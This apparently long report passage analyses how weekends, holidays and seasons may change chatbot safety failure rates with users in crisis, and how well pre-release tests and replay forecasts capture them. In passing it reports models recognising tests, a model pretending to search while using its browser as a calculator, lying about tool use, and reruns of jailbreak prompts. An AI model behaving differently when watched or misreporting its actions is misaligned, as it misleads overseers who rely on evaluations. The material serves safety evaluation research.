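The size of the gap between minors' and adults' failure rates is the weakest assumption. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a separate version with stronger protections. It automatically covers users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. Suppose that version fails 1% of minors in crisis, while the adult version fails 6% of the minors wrongly placed in it. Minors then do worse than adults on average only if the system mistakes more than a fifth of them for adults. If it mistakes fewer than a fifth, an influx of minors would lower the combined failure rate.

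Outside evidence on the teen version of ChatGPT does not yet show how often it gives unsafe answers. Klein (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* that researchers found it failed to alert parents promptly to unsafe interactions, but a late alert is a different failure from an unsafe answer. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that OpenAI has promised new evaluations for under-18s, which might help.

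Grading is another source of error. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A change of graders could easily produce a difference of 0.4 points, so the same graders should apply the same criteria to responses from both periods.

### False alarms and reviewers' workload

Developers rely on software to find crisis messages because people cannot read every message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes combining automated detection with trained human reviewers, including for teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's. The share of messages that involve a crisis affects how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms.

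Suppose a detector flags 90% of crisis messages (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages (its false-positive rate, q). Its precision, the proportion of flags that are correct, depends on the prevalence p:

precision = s × p / [s × p + q × (1 − p)]

With no change to the detector, precision rises from 31% at a prevalence of 0.05% to 39% at the weekend prevalence of 0.071%. Precision this low is normal for rare events. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

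Reviewers' workload also depends on the number of unsafe answers. The last row of the table shows this workload, assuming that a reviewer spends one minute on a false alarm and ten on a real case.

| | Weekday | Weekend: only other messages fall | Weekend: people switch to personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 450 | 640 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
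| Precision | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Review time (minutes) | 5,500 | 5,200 | 7,400 |

Precision is the same on both weekends, but one requires 5% less review time per day than a weekday and the other 35% more. Cutting weekend staff because precision has improved could therefore be a serious mistake, since delays grow quickly when a team has little slack. For example, a team that can do 6,000 minutes of review a day keeps up on weekdays but falls another 1,400 minutes behind on each day of the busier weekend.

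At ChatGPT's scale, this detector would produce about 3.6 million flags a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 7,500 eight-hour shifts each day, so reviewers could read only a selection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

The false-positive rate may also vary with the time of year. If students exaggerate their despair about exams and the rate rises to 0.15%, precision falls back to 30% even at the higher prevalence. Someone watching only precision would miss that both real cases and false alarms had become more common.

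### How many messages it takes to detect a change

The number of messages an evaluator must sample from each of two periods is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the rate in the ordinary period and p₂ is the rate in the period under test. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

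Detecting a 10% rise in the prevalence of crisis messages, from 0.05% to 0.055%, requires about 3.3 million messages per period. Failures are much rarer, so detecting a 10% rise from 3.7 per 100,000 requires about 45 million turns per period.

| Rise to detect | Prevalence, from 0.05% | Self-harm failures, from 3.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 million | 45 million |
| 20% | 860,000 | 12 million |
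| 43% | 210,000 | 2.8 million |
| 100% | 47,000 | 640,000 |

ChatGPT has more than enough traffic to supply samples this large. UNU puts its mid-2025 traffic at 29,000 messages a second, so 3.3 million messages arrive in under two minutes and 45 million in about 26 minutes. A sample should still cover the whole period, since two minutes of traffic represents only one time of day. The obstacle is the cost of grading so many messages. The largest sample that Williams and colleagues used, about 700,000 conversations, would reliably detect only a near-doubling of self-harm failures between two such periods.

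For a chatbot with 100,000 messages a day, detecting the 10% rise in prevalence would take 33 days per period, and detecting the same rise in failures would take well over a year. A two-week school holiday is too short for either.

These sample sizes assume that the evaluator labels every message correctly. With the detector from the previous example, a 10% rise in prevalence raises the number of flags by only 3%, because most flags are false alarms, and their number does not increase. Detecting the rise in prevalence from flags alone would take about 11 million messages per period. The formula also treats messages as independent, but one person in crisis may send several. This matters little when the sample is a small random fraction of a huge service's messages, because it will rarely include the same person twice. It matters more for a small chatbot that has to use every message.

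Comparing groups of users usually takes fewer conversations than comparing dates. In the example with minors, an evaluator would need about 25,000 crisis conversations from each period to detect the rise from 2.4% to 2.8% directly. The evaluator would need only about 370 conversations from each group to show that the model fails minors more often than adults (6% against 2%), and could then estimate the overall rate for any date by weighting the two rates by each group's share of crisis conversations.

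### Whether a worldwide user base evens out the changes

A chatbot with users all over the world might have no calendar-driven changes in users worth measuring. Summer in Canada is winter in Chile, school terms differ between countries, and it is always daytime somewhere. If these differences cancel out, a test on worldwide traffic from any week would be enough.

Much of the yearly variation cancels out worldwide. Suppose half of the traffic comes from northern countries with marked seasons, 10% from southern countries with the same cycle reversed, and 40% from places near the equator with no cycle. A northern peak 9% above the midpoint then shrinks to 3.6% worldwide.

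The effect of school holidays shrinks even more when measured against worldwide traffic. The summer drop in American homework messages that OpenAI reported is about 1.6% of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic, based on 2.5 billion messages a day. If nothing else changed, every other topic's worldwide share would rise by about the same percentage.

If Americans send 15% of all messages, the share of US messages on other topics would rise by about 12%. Growth abroad will make the worldwide average vary less, but it won't alter this change within the United States. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use deepened in more countries and grew across age groups.

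Weekends do not cancel out in the same way, because most countries take Saturday and Sunday off, although some rest on Friday and Saturday and time zones shift when the weekend starts and ends. Most countries also share New Year's Day. The daily cycle disappears from a worldwide chart that uses a single clock because the chart mixes one country's night with another's afternoon. Sorting messages by the user's local time makes the cycle visible again.

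An average can also stay flat while two age groups change in opposite directions. Suppose minors account for 20% of crisis conversations in spring. In summer their number falls by 20%, while the number among adults rises by 5%. The total stays the same, but the minors' share falls to 16%. With the failure rates used earlier, the combined failure rate drops from 2.8% to 2.64%, then rises again when school starts. A developer who tested the model in summer would see the lower rate.

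The worldwide average is the right figure for forecasting a model's total failures over a long period, but it is a poor guide for anything local. Idle reviewers who read only Japanese cannot replace reviewers who read Portuguese, and a child in Ohio is no safer when fewer children in Australia are in distress.

The largest calendar shifts occur in services without a worldwide user base to average them out, and these services also have the least data for measuring the shifts. For example, OpenAI reports that a national deployment of ChatGPT Edu in Estonia reaches more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, whose school holidays largely coincide. If they sent 200,000 messages a day in total, detecting a 10% rise in self-harm failures would require more than seven months of messages from each period being compared, assuming the failure rate matched that of GPT-5.4.

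### Which shifts are large enough to matter

One possible threshold is a change of about a quarter, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by about that much in measured self-harm failures. A calendar-driven change that large could hide a real improvement between two models or suggest one that didn't happen. The table applies this threshold to the main patterns and lists the assumption needed to extend each pattern to chatbot traffic.

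| Calendar shift | Assumption | Estimated effect | Reaches a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Crisis messages remain a fixed proportion of personal messages | Crisis share up 43% | Yes |
| 11 pm to 5 am | Crisis messages follow conversations by people with at least moderate depressive symptoms | Crisis share up by more than a third | Yes |
| December compared with June | Extreme suicidal thoughts follow a bell curve, as in the website study | Up to 74% more people with extreme scores | Yes, but the evidence is weak |
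| New Year's Day | Crisis messages follow suicide deaths | 33% more crisis messages | Yes, for one day |
| Minors' share of crisis conversations doubles | Failure rates of 6% for minors and 2% for adults | Failure rate up 17%; bad answers up 31% if the adult number stays the same | Only for the count |
| Mondays | Crisis messages follow suicide deaths | About 10% more crisis messages | No |
| American summer holidays | Only homework changes | Other topics' share up 12% nationally, 1.6% worldwide | No |

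The case for separate testing is strongest for weekends and nights, because they recur often enough for a developer to check the assumptions within weeks. If the weekend and night effects were independent, together they would nearly double the crisis share on weekend nights. The actual increase is probably smaller, because much of the work traffic missing at weekends is also missing at night.

A 33% rise on New Year's Day adds less than 0.1% to the year's total, so it matters for staffing but hardly at all for a release decision. The December estimate could be the most important in the table or completely wrong.

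Improving the model can matter more than any of these shifts. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 updates led to a 65% lower rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. If the crisis share then rose to 1.43 times its earlier level, there would still be about half as many such responses per message as before the updates.

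## What tests before release cover and what they miss

A weekend or holiday shift in users matters for a release decision only if the developer's tests would miss it. To test how a model treats people in distress, developers mostly use hard conversations. Scores on these depend little on the date, but they don't show how many failures to expect. OpenAI also replays ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail, and that forecast depends on when the original conversations took place.

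### Hard conversations about self-harm

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The testers chose conversations likely to produce bad answers so that the test would stay hard enough to show further progress. In a separate review with a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

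The size of the improvement depends on the test set. OpenAI reports that the same two versions of GPT-5 scored 87.4% and 93.3% on another set of hard prompts, about self-harm intent. Failures fell by 47% on this set, compared with 61% on the larger one.

OpenAI now publishes such scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for two kinds of self-harm test. One uses fixed prompts, and graders check only the model's final reply. The other uses simulated users, so the conversation changes in response to what the model writes, and graders check every reply.

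| Model | Safe replies, fixed prompts | Safe replies, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on fixed prompts but slightly worse with simulated users, so even two tests of the same subject can rank models differently. Real users may see fewer unsafe replies than the fixed-prompt scores suggest, because OpenAI runs those tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards.

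OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds test conversations that reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole. It also includes tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the results do not cover teenagers whom its age-prediction system mistakes for adults.

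### Whether a change in users leaves the scores valid

Hard tests are meant to produce results that don't depend on how common crises are. The tester starts with a conversation with someone in crisis and checks how the model responds. If twice as many of these conversations take place in December, the model's response to each one stays the same. This is a good argument for using hard tests to choose the safer of two models, as long as the test set represents the people and situations found in real use.

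A single safety score is an average that depends on the mix of conversations in the test set. Suppose that model A fails 2% of conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent and 20% of those with only indirect signs, while model B fails 6% and 12%. If 80% of the test conversations are explicit, A looks safer, with an overall failure rate of 5.6% against B's 7.2%. If the two kinds are equally common, B looks safer, with 9% against A's 11%. A holiday that changed how openly people describe their distress could therefore change which model is the better choice, even if the models stayed the same.

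The test set can also leave out groups of users. OpenAI builds its hard tests around conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the tests reflect whoever was using ChatGPT when those failures happened. If most of the failures came from term time, students at home for the summer could be missing from the tests, and reweighting the results would not correct for their absence.

Leaving situations out of the tests causes similar problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the hard test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models. Responding to a short first message from someone who has been drinking on New Year's Eve is a different task, as is finding support for a teenager when the school counsellor is away.

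Hard tests also give no estimate of how many failures will occur. Williams and colleagues published both hard-test scores and failure rates in real use for four models, so the two measures can be compared.

| Model | Failures on hard self-harm prompts | Self-harm failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

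Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, failures fell by 82% on the hard prompts but by only 33% in real use. The two rates can change by different amounts because the real-use rate is based on few failures and also depends on how many people in crisis were writing. Sometimes the changes are similar, as in October 2025, when failures fell by 61% on OpenAI's larger hard set and, by its estimate, by 65% in real use.

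Tests with simulated users and measurements from real use moved in opposite directions on emotional reliance, which means encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. With simulated users, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's replies were safe, up from 95.3% for GPT-5.2. In real use, failures rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. A developer relying on the simulated test alone would have expected an improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the test scores come from a July 2026 system card and may describe a later version of GPT-5.4. The rise could also come partly from more users seeking a close relationship with the chatbot.

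Tests can also show a decline where live measurements show an improvement. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard emotional-reliance test (78.5% against 81.2%), but OpenAI measured an improvement among real users with high statistical confidence. OpenAI presents hard tests and live measurements as complementary, and says live measurements can capture changes in users' behaviour.

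### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation forecasts a new model's failures by replaying past conversations with it. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
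4. A grading model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release. Eleven categories were kinds of unsafe content, including self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool.

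The researchers publicly registered their forecasts in March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they used for comparison. The forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, but not strictly predictions made before release.

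Replayed conversations look much more like ordinary use than hand-written tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation came from a test, it flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the traditional tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replayed conversation only because it has recognised a test.

Newer models may be better at recognizing tests. OpenAI reported that when it replayed its own employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. Coding tasks need simulated tools and files, which may reveal the test, so the rate could be much lower for ordinary chats.

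Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone in distress might well choose a Temporary Chat for privacy. If people do this more often while staying with relatives at Christmas, the sample would miss part of the change that an evaluator wants to see.

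### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three model releases, 13 categories of unsafe content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, while the hard prompts did so for 7.

The predicted rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Forecasts are most useful when rates change substantially, and the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

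Some of the misses were large, including in categories that matter for people in distress. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies. The "mental health" category covers replies that reinforce delusions, mania or paranoid beliefs.

| Category | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
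| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, had the largest error, a factor of 21. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

Chance could explain the forecast's error on self-harm but not on emotional reliance. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, it rested on about 11 self-harm failures. That count is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 10 per 100,000, which includes the measured 3.7. The emotional-reliance forecast would rest on about 21 failures, consistent with a true rate of roughly 6 to 16, far below the measured 32.1.

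OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.4's self-harm failures were common enough to measure, at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 27,000. If minors accounted for a tenth of them, failures with minors would occur in about 1 in 270,000 replies, which is too rare to measure. Failures with minors on a particular weekday or holiday would be rarer still.

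Forecasts are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting exact rates. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both models. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give roughly 40% fewer unsafe mental-health replies, with no significant change for self-harm. Because both models responded to the same conversations, a change in the user mix cannot explain a difference between them. But predicting how many failures will occur in July also requires knowing who will use the chatbot then.

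OpenAI could not fairly compare the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 system card with the later rates because it changed its simulation so much after the card. Repeated changes like this would also make it hard to tell whether forecasts are less accurate at some times of year.

### Whether the misses show a seasonal effect

None of these tests reports a safety failure rate by weekday, season or holiday. Williams and colleagues plot weekly rates for each category, but they do not compare weekdays with weekends or holiday weeks with ordinary ones. Their sampling dates allow a rough look at Christmas, because they replayed conversations from one period and checked the forecasts in another.

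| Model | Dates of the replayed conversations | Dates of the check | Self-harm forecast per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 August – 11 November 2025 | 12 November – 9 December 2025 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 November – 9 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 – 31 January 2026 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 December 2025 – 31 January 2026 | 12–26 March 2026 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

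The late-autumn forecast was too low for the Christmas period, and the Christmas forecast was too high for March. There were too few failures to attribute this to a December peak in suicidal thoughts, although such a peak would produce the same pattern. The late-autumn forecast of 1.3 comes from about two failures, and the measured Christmas rate of 5.0 from about ten. The study made 60 forecasts, so a few gaps that large would be likely by chance. The measured rate also did not rise at Christmas, going from 5.5 in the weeks before to 5.0 over the holidays, although the model had changed in between.

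The forecast of emotional reliance for March, based on the Christmas period, was a third of the measured rate. This does not fit a simple explanation based on holiday loneliness either, because if people had become more attached to the chatbot at Christmas, the forecast should have been too high. Weekends cannot explain the error, because they made up 29% of the days in the winter sample and 27% of those in March.

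Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error. They measured errors in the replay itself by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the result with its real rates. They measured the effect of changed conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old conversations from GPT-5.2 with its replies to the newer ones. The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The emotional-reliance forecast was wrong by a factor of 3, so changed conversations cannot account for all of that error.

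Even the part that comes from changed conversations may not be seasonal. A replayed conversation contains the old model's earlier replies, and the new model writes only the next one. If GPT-5.4 tends to build a close relationship over many messages, replaying GPT-5.2's conversations would not show this at any time of year. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in a row, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

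The strongest sign that timing matters is that rates changed while the same model was in service. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. For the categories with the largest changes, switching to a new model made more difference than time within a deployment. The analysis covers only releases before GPT-5.4, because the data for that model did not span a comparable part of its deployment.

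Much of this variation may be noise. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, which would contain one or two self-harm failures, so one more failure could double the weekly rate. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding weeks with less than half the median number of conversations, but that rule would also exclude a holiday week if traffic fell far enough.

OpenAI also changes its models while they are in service. Williams and colleagues warn that some of the variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer. Updates to the model itself can have large effects. OpenAI reports that the original GPT-5.5 Instant failed on hard self-harm prompts 15.6% of the time, the May 2026 version 12.5% and the June version 6.3%. Someone comparing that model's failures in spring and summer could easily have mistaken these improvements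 for a seasonal effect. Such updates remain common, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Long and recent sampling windows

An evaluator who replays past conversations has to choose how far back to go. Williams and colleagues chose long sampling windows, partly to protect against seasonal changes, but later concluded that recent windows might have been better because rates changed so much within each deployment. OpenAI likewise suggests using the most recent data to reduce errors from changing traffic.

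This advice is reasonable for gradual trends, but the researchers did not test it against seasonal changes. Their "long" windows lasted 4 to 14 weeks, so none covered a full year. They list seasonal variation, along with world events and new tools, among the reasons past traffic may differ from future traffic.

Suppose a chatbot's failure rate grows by 2% a month and is an additional 20% higher every December. The table shows how a forecast based on the preceding month and one based on the average of the preceding twelve months can each fail.

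| Month to forecast | Using the preceding month | Using the preceding twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| December | 18% too low | 25% too low |
| January | 18% too high | 10% too low |
| March | 2% too low | 10% too low |

In this example, the recent window does better than the long window in December and March but worse in January, just after the peak. The long window includes a December, but the other eleven months dilute it, so a year of data does not forecast any particular season well.

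The long window's advantage is that it contains people and situations a recent one may lack. An evaluator can use those conversations to measure how often the model fails each group, and recent traffic to estimate how common each group is now. Neither source shows how common a group will be next month, so that estimate has to come from the same season in earlier years.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

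Researchers outside a chatbot company rarely have access to its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the rates in real use.

Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic, but they were still useful. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which helps graders detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could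 be due to chance.

The age of the WildChat data matters for calendar questions. Its users chose to try GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free service and agreed to have their conversations published. They may include few of the people who would confide in a chatbot today, especially those who want privacy. The conversations are dated, so a researcher could replay those from December separately. But at GPT-5.4's measured rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, the whole sample of 100,000 would contain about four failures, too few to show a seasonal pattern across twelve months.

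### What changing prompts did to small models

The LENS study (April 2026) also used WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum measured how prompts changed over time and whether models trained on older prompts did worse on newer ones. They trained three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on different parts of the data. For the comparisons over time, they trained one version on prompts up to an earlier date and another on those prompts plus later ones. Both versions answered prompts from the later period, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

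The prompts changed over time. Sets from different periods had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.96 for randomly chosen sets, on a scale from 0 (little in common) to 1 (very similar). Later prompts also tended to be longer and give more detailed instructions. The models trained on older prompts lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. Excluding ties, they lost about 54%, a modest disadvantage.

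Seegmiller and Preum's main figure is much larger, a "73% average loss". This is the share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost, averaged over changes in time, user group and location, not a 73% drop in performance. Models trained on one group of users and tested on another lost about 87% of comparisons, and those trained and tested on data from different places lost 88%.

These results do not show that who is writing matters twice as much as when they write. In the comparisons over time, both versions were trained on many of the same older prompts, which made them more alike, while the versions trained on different user groups had no such overlap. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so a model trained on their prompts had an advantage when that template appeared in the test.

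LENS also cannot isolate a seasonal effect, because its "months" divide up little more than a year of data. Both the change in prompts and the loss in performance grew with the gap between training and testing. That looks more like steady drift than a yearly cycle, although data with only one December cannot rule one out.

The study is only indirect evidence about safety. GPT-4o judged which answer was better overall, so a model could lose by ignoring a formatting instruction and still answer a person in crisis well. Large commercial chatbots are also trained on far more varied data than these small models were, which may make them less sensitive to a change in prompts. A similar comparison that graded replies to people in distress, with separate results for holidays and ordinary weeks, would give safety evaluators much more direct evidence.

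## Testing whether a model's answers depend on the date

A model can fail more often on some dates even if its users and their requests stay the same. The date in its instructions might change how it answers, or its usual advice might be wrong because a school or clinic is closed. Either would raise the conditional failure rate, meaning the failure rate for a given type of user and request. An evaluator cannot detect this increase by reweighting old results for a new mix of users.

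### How a model learns the date

A language model has no clock. It can get the date from the system prompt, a tool such as web search, or the user's own words. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, but that updates to the apps' system prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to build on the model. alespignaNT's *System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy of one app's instructions, also gives the day of the week. If nothing updates the date later, someone who starts a chat on 24 December and returns on the 27th may get advice meant for Christmas Eve.

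Some models receive a date that the tester never sees. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty in *Dating the Model*, OpenAI's servers still added the date. With open models, the chat template (the code that formats a request) often inserts it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined six such models, whose templates all give the day, month and year but not the weekday. Llama 3.1's template uses 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date, so by default every conversation is dated to a Friday in summer.

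ChatGPT can check a system clock through features such as Search. According to Slashdot's *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?*, each check uses part of the limited amount of text the model can handle at once.

When given no date, a model tends to assume it is still roughly when its training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that trained assistants named a year within one year of that point. Putting a different year in the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but it changed which years the models wrote about in the past tense in only 1.7%. A model can therefore name the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one. An error of one year also changes the weekday of a given date. For example, Christmas Day was a Thursday in 2025 but is a Friday in 2026.

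### The winter-break claim of December 2023

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving them to finish the work. OpenAI replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional, and that it was looking into a fix (Science Times, 2023). Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slow down in December.

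Three days later, the developer Rob Lynch posted a test of this idea. Lynch sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 954 times, half with a system prompt that gave the month as May and half with December. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports that the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. Lynch's post, which Simon Willison quotes, gives a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month had no effect on average length, a gap this large would occur less than once in four million repeats of the test.

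Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. Arawjo also objected that Lynch's t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a bell curve. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that a more suitable test showed no difference.

The failed replication is stronger evidence against Lynch's result than the statistical objection, because a t-test with 477 answers in each group is usually reliable even when the data are skewed. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the effect were as large as Lynch measured, a test with 240 answers per month would detect it about 96% of the time. If Arawjo's 240 was the total for both months, the test would detect it 74% of the time. A test with 80 answers per month would miss the effect nearly half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence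 against it.

Repeated testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Someone who checks the results five times while collecting data, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Repeated checking is unlikely to explain a p-value as small as Lynch's. More likely, the two prompts produced answers of different lengths for reasons unrelated to the season, or the service changed between batches. Running one December prompt 477 times gives a precise average for that prompt, but little evidence about December in general. Testing a seasonal claim requires many dates from each month.

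On 25 January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness", but did not mention dates or seasons. In February, Fortune (2024) still presented the seasonal theory as a possible explanation.

### Later tests that changed only the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models on every date in 2024, using questions whose answers do not depend on the date. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 points on mathematics. Because these are the extremes of a whole year, two dates picked at random would differ by much less.

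Accuracy was not consistently higher in any season. The typical correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where zero means no trend. The correlation alone could miss a slump confined to December, but a slump common to all models would make their scores rise and fall together. Instead, any two models' scores moved in the same direction on a given date 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

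Zahran and colleagues found that changing from one date in 2024–2026 to another switched a median of 6.6% of individual answers between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing how many prompts the computer processed at once. The date mostly seems to act like any other small disturbance, changing answers that were already borderline.

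The evidence on safety is thinner. No date in that three-year range significantly changed how often the six models refused 100 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. The researchers also took 786 jailbreaks (prompts that had got a small Llama model to give harmful answers) and reran them with eight other dates. Between 68% and 85% still worked, depending on the date. All 786 were chosen because they had worked on the original date, so almost any change could only lower the number, and the drop does not show that the original date was more dangerous. An evaluator who collects bad answers from Christmas Day and reruns the prompts with a March date would see the same misleading improvement.

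Neither study tested conversations with people in crisis, and most of the models were small by current standards. The studies make a general December slump unlikely, but they cannot rule out that the date affects how a particular chatbot answers people in crisis.

### Knowing the time and using it

A bigger concern is that a model may know the time but fail to account for it. *Before You Continue* (2026) presents TASC, a benchmark of 3,418 inputs built from 128 templates. It covers everyday activities such as taking medicine, preparing for surgery and storing food. Each conversation contains an event, a time rule and a later request that doesn't mention the rule. In one example, a patient due for sedation at 11:30 may drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05, after the cutoff, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in gulps or sips. Kimi K3, a Chinese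 model, recommended steady sips.

A reply counts as catching the violation only if it points out the conflict and changes the advice. The researchers also asked the models directly how much time had passed or remained. They included requests that broke no rule to measure false alarms. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Durations correct | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
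| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.7% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 92.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

In a second set of 33 scenarios, each model answered both questions about the same situation. The models worked out the duration correctly in 364 of 428 cases, but in 226 of those 364 (62%) they still missed the violation when the user made an ordinary request. Stating the elapsed time in the system prompt fixed 46% of all the misses in this set, compared with only 20% in the main set.

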